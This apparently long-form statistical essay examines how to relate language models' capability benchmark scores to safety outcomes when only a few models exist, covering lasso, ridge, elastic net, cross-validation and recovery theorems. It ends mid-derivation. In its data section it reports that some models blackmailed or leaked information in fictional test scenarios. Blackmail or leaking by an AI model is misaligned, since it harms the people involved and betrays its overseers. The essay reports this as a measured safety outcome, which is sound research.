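# Estimating how AI capabilities relate to safety outcomes when there are few models and many measures

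## What is being estimated, and why there are too few models

Language models are scored on two kinds of benchmark. Capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, measure what a model can do, such as answer exam questions, repair software or plan a sequence of steps. Safety benchmarks measure how it behaves where harm is possible, for instance whether it refuses to help with a crime. Researchers want to know how the capability scores relate to the safety scores. The standard tool is regression, which expresses an outcome as a weighted sum of other measurements and estimates the weights from examples. There are too few examples, because each one is an entire AI model. A study seldom has more than a few dozen models, and it has at least as many capability measures.

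### The quantities and the equation

A model's capability profile is its scores on several capability measures. The safety outcome is the measured behaviour that researchers want to explain, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. The panel is the set of models for which they have all these measurements.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested a fairly typical panel of up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For one safety outcome, each model made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, and they recorded how often it blackmailed someone or leaked information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Only 18 models had valid scores on all three of the study's main safety benchmarks,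 so a regression that needs complete rows can use only those 18.

The choice of safety outcome matters even before any statistical model is fitted, because some safety scores partly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 26 chat models, rescored safety tests where necessary so that higher always meant safer. This makes the direction consistent, but a high score can still mean different things. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues ran, gives a model access to software tools and instructions to carry out harmful tasks. Its safety score is one minus the fraction of the task completed, so a model that tries and fails gets the same score as one that refuses. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the second-lowest GPQA score, but those two scores aren't enough to tell whether it refused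 the tasks or was unable to do them.

The simplest equation that connects the two sides is the linear model (a statistician's use of the word "model", which has nothing to do with AI). For AI model i it reads

y_i = b_1 x_i1 + b_2 x_i2 + … + b_p x_ip + e_i

and for the whole panel at once, y = Xb + e. Here n is the number of AI models and p the number of capability measures. The column y holds n safety outcomes. X is a table with n rows and p columns, in which row i is the capability profile of model i and x_ij is its score on measure j. The list b holds p coefficients, one weight for each measure, and e is the noise.

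Ren and colleagues rescaled each column of scores to mean 0 and variance 1. If researchers do this to X and also subtract the average from y, they need no constant term, and b_j is the expected difference in safety between two models that are one standard deviation apart on measure j and equal on all the others. *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2019) describes such an equation as a surface plus noise, with the scientific truth in the surface. The noise, e, contains measurement error and everything that affects safety but is missing from X, such as a developer's policy on refusals.

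### Predicting, finding what matters, and changing it

A company about to release a model may want to predict its score on an expensive safety test before running the test. For prediction, only the sum Xb has to be accurate, even if individual coefficients are badly wrong. A researcher who asks which capabilities go with unsafe behaviour needs to estimate b itself, and especially which of its entries differ from zero. Someone who asks whether a model would become less safe if its developer trained it to write better code is asking about the effect of a change that nobody made in the data. People often use one regression to answer all three questions, which is a mistake because each question needs different evidence.

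Prediction is the easiest goal to check, because we can test whether the regression accurately predicts safety outcomes for new AI models. According to *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018), prediction requires a large dataset of inputs and outputs, a procedure that maps inputs to outputs, and a measure of how well the mapping performs.

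A regression can predict well even if its coefficients are wrong. Very different sets of measures can predict about equally well, and Cameron (2019), in *Machine Learning in Economics*, warns that the lasso, a regression that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, need not pick the correct variables even when it predicts well, especially if the variables are correlated. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows why a wrong equation can even predict better than the right one. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the outcome's own variance, the squared bias from using the wrong equation, and the variance from estimating the equation on a limited sample. Dropping a capability that matters only a little adds some bias, but it also removes the variance from estimating a coefficient that the panel could barely estimate anyway. With 20 models, this often lowers the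 total error, so the regression that predicts best may misdescribe how capabilities relate to safety outcomes.

The panel alone cannot answer the question about change, however large it is. Hernán and colleagues give the example that a previous hospital stay helps predict which patients with heart failure will die, but this does not mean that hospitals should stop admitting them. Adding more variables to the regression does not reliably help. Smoking in pregnancy, for example, lowers birthweight. If researchers hold birthweight fixed, smoking can appear to protect low-weight babies, because the adjustment removes part of smoking's effect and introduces a new bias. Similarly, if training on code also improves planning, a regression that holds planning fixed does not estimate the effect of code training on safety. Hernán and colleagues conclude that no metric computed from the data can check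 a causal estimate, so researchers have to know the causal structure or run an experiment.

### Few models, many measures

Testing is expensive, which is part of why n is small. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks for agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, put the median cost of testing one agent on a selection of those benchmarks at roughly $800, and a single run on one of them, GAIA, reached $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of an expensive frontier model through a software benchmark cost over $2,200, so prices have not obviously come down. These are all capability tests, but safety tests for agents involve the same long runs.

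A bigger budget would only partly solve the shortage of models, because few organisations train large ones. The 22 models that Wang and colleagues tested came from nine developers, and six of the models were from OpenAI. When the team expanded the part of the study that needed no tool use to 41 models, those models came from only 12 developers.

Models from one developer also resemble each other. They may share training data, architecture and safety training, so the second model adds less information than the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of exam answers to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one set, where chance agreement would be one third, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, and two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Pairs from the same company agreed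 more often, even after controlling for accuracy. Models from different companies can also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Shared exam mistakes are only indirect evidence, because the correlation that damages a regression is in e, the part of safety that the capability measures leave unexplained. Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. After they adjusted safety for capability, developers still differed substantially, with effect sizes of 0.34 for the blackmail scenarios and 0.57 for a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its refusals), on a scale where 1 would mean that the developer accounts for all the variation. These figures are rough because there were few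 models from each developer. A formula from survey sampling gives an approximate size for the loss of information. If n models fall into groups of m, and the noise within a group correlates at r, they are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent models for estimating an average. Taking r = 0.5 for illustration, 41 models from 12 developers are worth about 19 independent models.

Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but they mostly report scores on question-and-answer tests that are cheap to run, rather than safety outcomes. They also include whole families of variants of one base model. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) finds that two variants of the same base model tend to give more correlated answers than other pairs of models do, although the two distributions of correlations overlap.

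Capability measures are plentiful. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used cheap benchmarks to predict agent performance, not safety. It had 14 models and 19 cheap benchmarks, so p exceeded n even when counting each benchmark as one measure. The benchmarks contain about 59,700 test items, each of which can also serve as a measure, so there are over 4,000 items per model.

Testing each model on thousands of prompts makes its score more precise, but it does not make up for having few models. If a model gets a fraction q of m questions right, the standard error of its score is √(q(1 − q)/m), which shrinks as m grows. This error was already small in the study by Wang and colleagues. On the tests where they could calculate it, even the least precise model's score had an error of only 13–25% of the spread between models. Yet with 18 models, they could detect only correlations of about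 0.62 or more with the usual 80% reliability. When the true value is near zero, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models, so it does not depend on m. With 15 models it is about 0.27, as *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports for its own panel. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 100 independent models.

### Why the data do not settle the coefficients

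Suppose there are two models, A and B, and three capability measures, in arbitrary units. A scores 2 on coding, 1 on maths and 1 on knowledge, and its safety is 4. B scores 1, 2 and 1, and its safety is 5. Each of the following sets of coefficients fits both models perfectly.

| Coding | Maths | Knowledge | Safety of A | Safety of B | Prediction for C (1, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
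| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | 4 | 5 | −4 |

In the top row, more knowledge predicts more safety, in the middle row it is irrelevant, and in the bottom row it predicts more danger. All three rows fit the data equally well, but they give very different predictions for a new model C. There are infinitely many such rows, because adding 1 to the coding and maths coefficients and subtracting 3 from the knowledge coefficient changes nothing for A or B. Some adjustment of this kind exists whenever p exceeds n, because n equations cannot determine p unknowns. Song and colleagues call their own fit to all the test items at once "severely under-determined". To get a single answer, researchers have to add a preference from outside the data, typically a penalty on large or numerous coefficients.

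Having more models than measures can give a unique answer, but it may still be a poor one if the measures are strongly correlated (collinearity). If maths and coding scores rose and fell in perfect step, we could estimate only the sum of their two coefficients, not how it divides between them. When the scores move almost in step, the division depends on the few models that are better at one than the other, and a little noise in those models can turn two equal coefficients into a large positive one and a large negative one. For standardised measures, the variance of the estimate of b_j is about σ² / (n(1 − R_j²)), where n is the number of models, σ² is the variance of the noise and R_j² is the share of measure j's variation that the other measures account for. If two measures correlate at 0.95, estimating their coefficients takes about ten times as many models as it would for uncorrelated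 measures at the same precision.

Capability measures overlap, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 67.5% between capability benchmarks. If all twelve of theirs correlated at that level, estimating each coefficient would take nearly three times as many models as it would with uncorrelated benchmarks, for the same precision. The overlap is often greater within a single subject, and *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports high correlations among most mathematics benchmarks. The number of labels is a poor guide to how much separate information the scores contain. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that the 14 disciplines of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, amount to about 1.1 independent signals, while BigCodeBench, with a single label, yields 29. Collinearity does less harm to prediction, provided that scores in new models are correlated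 in the same way. A model trained narrowly for code would break that pattern, and predictions for it would depend on how the estimated effect was divided between coding and maths.

The last difficulty is that a regression on a small panel tends to have a lower error on the models used to fit it (in-sample error) than on other models (out-of-sample error). Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the squared in-sample error, so adding a measure can never raise that error, even if the measure is a column of random digits. The coefficients overfit, meaning that they absorb the noise of the particular panel. If the linear model is true and the measures are normally distributed, then with n models, p measures and noise variance σ², the average squared error is σ²(1 − p/n) in-sample and σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) out-of-sample. With 20 models, going from 5 measures to 15 lowers the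 in-sample value from 0.75σ² to 0.25σ² but raises the out-of-sample value from 1.36σ² to 4.75σ².

Researchers therefore test a regression on models it wasn't fitted to. In leave-one-out cross-validation, they fit it to all models but one, predict that one, and repeat for every model. Ndzomga, who used the method to choose small sets of test tasks, stresses that the tasks must be chosen again in each round, without the held-out case, or the estimated error will be too low. Similarity between models also lowers the estimated error, though less obviously, because a regression fitted to one Llama model predicts another more easily. Leaving out all of a developer's models together is a stricter test.

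### Capability scores as proxies for risk

Companies already act on capability scores. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe capability thresholds, which are levels of ability beyond which a company considers a system too risky to develop or release without further safeguards. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, which could be defined by capabilities. The EU's AI Act starts from a cruder proxy, the amount of computation used in training. Koessler and colleagues would prefer in principle to limit risk directly, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, but they judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They also say it is unclear whether the existing thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level.

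A threshold for dangerous capability concerns what a model could help someone do, which differs from how it behaves when tested. But anyone who uses a capability score in place of a safety measurement assumes that the two are closely related. If they are only weakly related, a capability limit will restrict some harmless models and allow some harmful ones, and the developer or regulator will still need to run the safety tests.

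## How penalised regression picks one answer

Penalised regression puts a penalty on the coefficients to pick one of the many answers that fit a small panel equally well. Different penalties lead to different coefficients, and we usually can't tell from the panel alone which penalty was right.

### Two models, three measures

Suppose model A scores 1 on coding, 0 on maths and 1 on knowledge, model B scores 0, 1 and 1, and both have a safety score of 1. Coefficients of 1 − t on coding, 1 − t on maths and t on knowledge fit both models exactly for every t, because each prediction is (1 − t) + t = 1. The example uses raw scores and no constant term, because centring would turn both safety scores into 0 and leave nothing to explain.

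One rule chooses the t that minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients, 2|1 − t| + |t|, which gives t = 1. Another minimises the sum of the squared coefficients, 2(1 − t)² + t², which gives t = 2/3. The table compares these two fits with a third exact fit, t = 0, and shows each one's prediction for a new model C that scores 1 on coding, 1 on maths and 0 on knowledge.

| Exact fit | Coding | Maths | Knowledge | Absolute sum | Sum of squares | Predicted safety of C |
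|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest absolute sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| t = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A researcher using the first rule would report that only knowledge is associated with safety, while one using the second would report that all three capabilities are.

The middle row is one third of A's profile plus one third of B's. Minimising the squared coefficients always produces a weighted sum of the observed profiles, so it assigns no effect to any combination of capabilities that is 0 for every model in the panel. Here that combination is coding plus maths minus knowledge, which is 0 for both A and B but 2 for C.

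Signal-processing researchers call the first rule basis pursuit. The lasso relaxes this rule by allowing small errors in the fit, which is sensible when the data contain noise (Foucart, Tadmor and Zhong, 2022, *On the Sparsity of LASSO Minimizers in Sparse Data Recovery*).

### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Let F(b) be half the mean squared error on the panel,

F(b) = (1/2n) Σ_i (y_i − x_i1 b_1 − … − x_ip b_p)²

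where every capability measure has mean 0 and variance 1, and y has mean 0. The three most common methods then minimise:

- ridge regression: F(b) + (λ/2) Σ_j b_j²
- lasso: F(b) + λ Σ_j |b_j|
- elastic net: F(b) + λ [α Σ_j |b_j| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ_j b_j²]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the lasso share of the elastic net's penalty. Scalings differ between papers and software packages. For instance, Foucart and colleagues use half the total squared error instead of half the mean, so their λ must be n times as large to give the same coefficients.

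The penalties are easiest to compare when the measures are uncorrelated. In that case the lasso moves each unpenalised coefficient towards zero by λ and stops if it gets there, while ridge divides each one by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.3, and α = 0.5 for the elastic net, the results are:

| Unpenalised | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
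| 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

The lasso produces exact zeros because its penalty rises at the full rate λ as soon as a coefficient moves away from zero. A measure's coefficient therefore stays at zero unless λ is smaller than the measure's covariance with the part of safety that the other measures don't explain. The ridge penalty is almost flat near zero, so even a useless measure gets a small coefficient.

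Standardising the measures matters more here than in ordinary regression. A benchmark score expressed as a percentage needs a coefficient one hundredth the size of the same score expressed as a fraction, so without standardising, the penalty on it would be much smaller.

A more direct way to prefer few coefficients would be to search for the smallest set that fits. Berk, Brugiapaglia and Hoheisel (2022), in *LASSO reloaded*, note that this search is computationally intractable in general, which is one reason the lasso uses absolute values. With 40 benchmarks the search is feasible, since there are only 658,008 ways to choose five of them. But with 15 models, some of those subsets will fit very well by luck, so faster computers don't solve the problem.

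### What the penalties assume

Each penalty corresponds to a belief about the true coefficients. If the noise is normally distributed, the ridge estimates are the most probable coefficients for someone who believed beforehand that all p of them came from one normal distribution centred on zero. Under this belief, most capabilities matter somewhat and none matters far more than the rest. The lasso, as Berk and colleagues point out, corresponds to a separate Laplace distribution for each coefficient, which has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than the normal. Under this belief, most capabilities barely matter and a few matter a lot. The elastic net corresponds to a belief between these two.

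Reading the penalty as a prior belief about the coefficients also explains why small panels need strong penalties. If the coefficients have prior variance v and the noise has variance σ², the matching ridge penalty is λ = σ²/(nv), where n is the number of models. For the same v and σ², the penalty is ten times as large with 15 models as with 150, so the estimates depend much more on the prior.

A zero coefficient from the lasso is weaker evidence of no relationship than it looks. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, observe that the lasso's Laplace prior gives no probability to a coefficient of exactly zero. The zeros appear only because the lasso reports the single most probable set of coefficients. In the table above, the third measure had an unpenalised coefficient of 0.1, which the penalty of 0.3 reduced to 0.

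When the measures are uncorrelated, we can calculate how often this happens from the distribution of each estimate, which Jagannath and Upadhye (2016) derive in *The LASSO Estimator*. The nonzero values follow a normal curve shifted towards zero by the penalty, and the rest of the probability sits at exactly zero. With 15 models, noise variance 0.5 and λ = 0.3, the unpenalised estimates have a standard error of about 0.18, so a true coefficient of 0.5 is estimated as zero in about 14% of panels, and a true zero is estimated as nonzero in about 10%. Jagannath and Upadhye also warn that large-sample approximations can misrepresent how the lasso behaves in finite samples, so the usual interval of two standard errors either side is unreliable for a lasso coefficient.

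Researchers sometimes refit the selected measures without a penalty to undo the shrinkage. This would restore the 0.9 and 0.5 in the example. But the lasso selected those measures partly because they looked strong in this panel, so the refitted coefficients tend to be too large.

### Principal components and the horseshoe

Principal component regression removes whole combinations of measures. A principal component is a weighted sum of the measures. The first is the sum along which the models vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A researcher computes the components from the capability scores alone, keeps the first m, and minimises

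Σ_i (y_i − c_1 z_i1 − … − c_m z_im)²

where z_ik is model i's score on component k. Multiplying the fitted c's by the component weights gives a coefficient for every benchmark. The method assumes that safety depends on the directions in which models differ most. If it depends on a skill that hardly varies separately from the rest, the researcher has discarded that skill before looking at a single safety score.

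Ridge regression is a less extreme version of principal component regression. Giannone and colleagues describe it as a regression on all the principal components, with less shrinkage for the more important ones. In the scaling used here, ridge keeps a fraction d/(d + λ) of the unpenalised coefficient of a component with variance d. Two benchmarks that correlate at 0.9 have one component with variance 1.9, roughly their average, and one with variance 0.1, the difference between them. With λ = 0.3, ridge keeps 86% of the first coefficient and 25% of the second, while principal component regression with m = 1 keeps all of the first and none of the second.

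The horseshoe has no simple penalty formula, so statisticians write it as a prior:

b_j ~ Normal(0, τ² w_j²), with each w_j drawn from a half-Cauchy distribution

The half-Cauchy covers positive numbers only. It often gives values close to zero, but its tail is so long that it has no finite mean. A small τ pulls all the coefficients towards zero, while a large w_j lets coefficient j stay far from it. Using the horseshoe thus means assuming that most capabilities have almost no effect and that a few may have very large ones. A strong coefficient stays nearly unshrunk, whereas the lasso subtracts as much from a coefficient of 0.9 as from one of 0.5. The result is a probability distribution over coefficients, none of them exactly zero, so the researcher still needs a rule for deciding which capabilities count. With 15 models, I expect most of these distributions to be wide, which would accurately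 reflect how little information the panel contains.

### Near-duplicate benchmarks

If a panel contains the same benchmark twice, the lasso penalty doesn't determine how the coefficient is split between the copies. Suppose their coefficients sum to 0.6. The splits (0.6, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.6) fit equally well and have the same absolute sum, so the software determines which one is reported. A ridge penalty depends on the sum of squares, which is 0.36, 0.18 and 0.36 for the three splits, so adding any amount of it leads to the even split.

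Real benchmarks are rarely identical, but near-duplicates cause much the same trouble. Take two benchmarks that correlate at 0.95 with each other, and at 0.52 and 0.50 with safety. With λ = 0.3 as before, and all three variables standardised, the coefficients are:

| Method | Benchmark with 0.52 | Benchmark with 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Lasso | 0.22 | 0 |
| Elastic net (α = 0.5) | 0.22 | 0.12 |
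| Ridge | 0.26 | 0.20 |

If the two benchmarks' correlations with safety had been swapped, the lasso would have kept the second benchmark and dropped the first. With 15 models and normally distributed scores, the difference between those correlations has a standard error of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.02 is well within sampling error. It would not support a claim that "science questions predict safety and maths questions do not". The lasso selects the right measures consistently only if the correlations among them meet certain conditions, which overlapping benchmarks may well violate.

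*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proposed the elastic net partly for this reason. The elastic net tends to keep or drop strongly correlated measures together, and in the paper's simulations and real data it often outperformed the lasso while keeping a similar number of measures. Zou and Hastie considered the lasso "not a very satisfactory variable selection method" when p, the number of measures, is much larger than n, the number of models. The lasso cannot keep more measures than there are models, however many matter.

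Spreading the weight makes the coefficients more stable, but it doesn't show that both benchmarks matter. If safety depended on just one of them, the elastic net would still give the other some of the weight. The pair's combined weight is safer to interpret than either coefficient alone.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

At λ = 0 the lasso is ordinary least squares, and if λ is large enough it sets every coefficient to zero. Foucart and colleagues give the threshold, which for standardised measures and the scaling used here is the largest absolute covariance between any one measure and safety. Researchers have to choose a value in between, usually by cross-validation.

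The simplest approach is to compute the leave-one-out error for each candidate λ and keep the λ with the lowest. Since the held-out models then help to choose λ, that lowest error is too optimistic, and nested cross-validation avoids this with two loops. With 15 models it works as follows:

1. Set one model aside.
2. For each candidate λ, run leave-one-out cross-validation on the other 14, and keep the λ with the lowest average error.
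3. Refit on all 14 with that λ and predict the model from step 1.
4. Repeat for each of the 15 models and average the 15 errors.

The researcher has to standardise the measures again for every fit, using only the models in that fit. With 50 candidate values, the procedure requires 10,500 small regressions and 15 refits, which an ordinary laptop can run quickly. The average in step 4 estimates how well the whole procedure, including the choice of λ, predicts the outcome for a new model. To get the final coefficients, the researcher runs step 2 once more on all 15 models.

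λ is hard to choose reliably because step 2 compares averages of only 14 squared errors. If the errors are independent and normal, such an average has a standard error of about 38% of its own value. Comparisons between two values of λ are more precise because both use the same models, but one unusual model can still determine which value is chosen. If 13 models have typical errors and one has an error three times as large, that model accounts for about 40% of the sum of squared errors. So λ may change a lot depending on whether, for example, the one model with an exceptionally strict refusal policy is in the training set. Some researchers prefer the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. With so few models, that margin is wide, and the rule can easily remove every measure.

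A change in λ matters most when the selected measures are strongly correlated. Berk and colleagues derive a local limit on how fast the lasso coefficients can change with λ. In the scaling used here, the limit is √k/d, where k is the number of selected measures and d is the smallest variance of any principal component of those measures. It is about 1.4 for two uncorrelated measures. For two with a correlation of 0.95 it is about 28, so changing λ by 0.01 could move the coefficients by up to 0.28. The coefficients reach this limit when they have opposite signs, a pattern that researchers are tempted to interpret with claims such as "coding makes models less safe, but maths makes them safer".

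Some formulas set λ without cross-validation. Giannone and colleagues used one in their simulations, λ = 1.1 √(σ²/n) Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.05/(2p)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the standard normal curve. For 15 models (n), 40 measures (p) and a noise variance (σ²) of 0.5, it gives a λ of about 0.65. At that value, the lasso would drop every measure unless at least one correlated with safety above 0.65. The formula also needs σ², which can't be estimated well from so few models.

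I therefore think any lasso study of 15 models should publish all 15 values of λ from the outer loop and the measures selected each time, so that readers can see whether leaving out a single model changes the selection.

### Is it reasonable to bet on sparsity?

Many statisticians defend the lasso with an argument called the bet on sparsity. If only a few of the p coefficients are truly nonzero, sparse methods like the lasso can do well. If most are nonzero and n is much smaller than p, no method can estimate them accurately, so little is lost by using the lasso.

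Giannone and colleagues tested how often the favourable case occurs, using six well-known economic datasets. Their regression gives each coefficient a probability q of being nonzero, and assumes the nonzero ones come from a normal distribution whose variance is also unknown. The data can then support a few large coefficients, many small ones, or something in between. Before seeing the data, they treated every value of q as equally likely.

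Only one dataset, on murder rates in US states, clearly favoured a sparse answer. Out of 284 candidate controls, squared income entered the regression 65% of the time, and the next most frequent control entered about 10% of the time. Two datasets, on economic growth across 90 countries and on court rulings about government seizure of property, favoured including every predictor. For US industrial production, the best value of q was about 0.23, or 30 of 130 predictors, but the data didn't show which 30. Giannone and colleagues call the belief that a small set of predictors stands out an "illusion of sparsity", and they show that assuming a low q in advance makes the pattern look clearer than it is.

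The lasso can make it look as if only a few predictors matter when many do. In simulations with 200 observations and 100 predictors, all of which truly mattered, the lasso kept far too few. It dropped predictors because their individual effects were small, although together they predicted a good deal. Giannone and colleagues' own method also tended to find too few when the predictors explained only 5% of the variation in the outcome.

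These findings may not carry over to AI models. None of the six full datasets had more predictors than observations. One prediction test did, because it fitted 60 predictors to a random half of the 90 countries, and small regressions predicted worse there too. The dataset closest in size to a panel of AI models had 68 annual observations of stock returns and 16 predictors, and it barely changed the initial assumption that every q was equally likely. We probably can't learn from a panel of 15 models whether the truth is sparse either. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give a dense answer when the truth is sparse, if a few relevant predictors correlate strongly with many irrelevant ones. Capability benchmarks might well be correlated in this way.

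The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because the bet on sparsity concerns recovering the coefficients, while Giannone and colleagues show that many small, heavily shrunk coefficients often predict better than a few large ones. They don't claim that anyone can recover a hundred small coefficients from a few observations. Their result is a good reason to try ridge first if the only goal is to predict a safety score, but it is mostly bad news for anyone who wants to know which capabilities matter. They also cite the economists Abadie and Kasy, who found that with uncorrelated predictors, selection does well when the real effects are clearly separated from zero, and ridge does better when effects range smoothly from small to large.

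### When capabilities share a general factor

The high correlations between capability benchmarks suggest that a general factor, a single underlying level of ability, drives much of each score. Suppose safety depends on this factor alone. The true relationship is then about as sparse as possible when the predictors are principal components, with one nonzero coefficient, but dense when the predictors are the benchmarks themselves, because every benchmark carries some information about the factor. Giannone and colleagues make the general point that whether a relationship is sparse depends on how we express the predictors.

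Suppose ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.675, the average that Ren and colleagues found, and their remaining variation is independent. One benchmark captures 68% of the variance in the general factor, the average of three captures 86%, and the average of all ten 95%. A lasso that keeps three benchmarks may predict safety quite well, but which three it keeps means very little, because any other three would predict it equally well. Ridge or a regression on the first component would predict somewhat better, without making three capabilities look special.

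Estimation is harder when safety depends instead on coding skill beyond what general ability predicts. Although only one skill matters, the regression needs the other benchmarks to subtract general ability from the coding score. With the same ten benchmarks, the best estimate of that extra skill puts a weight of about 1.59 on coding and −0.17 on each of the other nine. A lasso is likely to drop the nine small weights, which would leave general ability mixed into the estimate. A regression on the first component alone would miss the effect completely.

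A reasonable compromise is to include the general factor as an unpenalised variable and apply the lasso to the individual benchmarks. The coding effect then needs only two nonzero coefficients, one for coding and one for the general factor. Giannone and colleagues similarly always keep each country's initial GDP in the regression for their growth data. The researcher has to define the factor before looking at the safety scores, because afterwards they can always find some transformation of the measures that makes the answer look sparse.

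## Theory: when few observations are enough

The lasso always returns some list of coefficients. Statisticians have worked out when that list is close to the truth even though p exceeds n. The theorems below all assume that the linear model is correct. Most also assume that only k of the p coefficients differ from zero, and some require noise that is independent across observations and normally distributed. If b is the true list of coefficients and b̂ the estimate, "close to the truth" can mean any of the following:

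- Small prediction error: (1/n) Σ_i (x_i·b̂ − x_i·b)² is small, where x_i·b is the weighted sum for model i.
- Accurate coefficients: Σ_j (b̂_j − b_j)² is small.
- Correct selection: b̂_j is zero exactly where b_j is zero, and has the right sign everywhere else.

Suppose the true coefficients are 0.5 for coding and 0 for maths. Estimates of 0.48 and 0.02 are accurate and predict well, but they fail at selection because the maths estimate isn't exactly zero.

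### Prediction needs the least

A guarantee for prediction needs no condition on how the capability measures correlate. If λ is at least as large as the biggest covariance between any measure and the noise, then

(1/n) Σ_i (x_i·b̂ − x_i·b)² ≤ 4λ Σ_j |b_j|

The proof uses the fact that the lasso estimate b̂ minimises the penalised error, so the penalised error at b̂ can't exceed the penalised error at b. Expanding the squares shows that half the prediction error is at most λ Σ|b̂_j − b_j| + λ(Σ|b_j| − Σ|b̂_j|), which is at most 2λ Σ|b_j|. This bound holds even if some benchmarks are duplicates.

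The required λ is about σ√(2 log p / n), where σ² is the noise variance, so the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With 40 measures, σ² = 0.5 and absolute coefficients that sum to 1, getting the bound down to 0.1 takes about 5,900 models. Actual errors are usually far smaller than such worst-case bounds.

The guarantee also covers only the capability profiles already in the panel, not those of new models.

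### Restricted isometry

Accurate coefficients require that different lists of coefficients lead to different predictions. With p > n this can't hold for all lists, but it can hold for sparse ones. For any whole number m, the restricted isometry constant δ_m is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_m) Σ_j c_j² ≤ (1/n) Σ_i (x_i·c)² ≤ (1 + δ_m) Σ_j c_j²

for every list c with at most m nonzero entries. In words, any m measures behave almost as if they were uncorrelated. For standardised measures, δ_2 is simply the largest absolute correlation between two of them.

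Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, studied a close relative of the lasso that minimises Σ|b_j| among all coefficients that fit the data to within a known noise level. They proved that if δ_3k + 3δ_4k < 2, the estimation error is at most a constant times the noise level, so recovery is exact without noise. The constant is about 8.8 when δ_4k is 1/5. If the remaining coefficients are small instead of zero, the error bound also grows in proportion to the sum of their absolute values.

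The bound holds for any noise of a given size, including noise an adversary has chosen to cause the most error, so it doesn't improve as n grows. Even someone who knew in advance which k measures mattered could not do fundamentally better against such noise.

The condition is easiest to satisfy when the entries of X are independent random draws, in which case it holds with very high probability for k up to a constant times n / log(p/n). Donoho independently obtained a similar result for normally distributed entries, with n proportional to p. Someone who collects existing AI models can't choose random measurements the way engineers often can.

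Later work has settled how far the condition can be relaxed for the lasso itself. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO*, writes the requirement in terms of t = m/k:

- δ_m < √((t − 1)/t) if t is at least 4/3
- δ_m < t/(4 − t) if t is smaller

This condition only needs to hold for one value of m that is at least 2. If it does, and λ is large enough relative to the noise, the length of the coefficient error, √(Σ(b̂_j − b_j)²), is at most a constant times √k λ. Earlier proofs for penalised methods needed much stricter limits. In the closely related problem of recovering a low-rank matrix, one well-known theorem required a constant below 0.191 at t = 4, while the sharp limit is 0.866.

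The threshold is sharp because Zhang also constructs counterexamples above it, within a margin of 1/k. In these, the data contain no noise, yet the lasso's error is at least as large as the true coefficients for every λ. These are deliberately bad cases, so a panel that exceeds the threshold may still give good estimates. *On Sparse Vector Recovery Performance in Structurally Orthogonal Matrices via LASSO* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) likewise describes restricted isometry results as sufficient but often conservative in practice.

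The explicit constants are also too large to be useful for a small panel. Even with δ_m = 0, the constant in the 2026 theorem is 16. With three relevant measures and λ = 0.3, the error bound would be about 8.3, while standardised coefficients are normally below 1.

### Restricted eigenvalues and the rate k log(p)/n

Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov (2008), in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector*, used a weaker condition that fits the lasso more closely. Let d be the difference between the estimated and true coefficients, and J the set of relevant measures. They showed that, with high probability, the lasso's errors on the irrelevant measures add up to at most three times its errors on the relevant ones:

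Σ_{j not in J} |d_j| ≤ 3 Σ_{j in J} |d_j|

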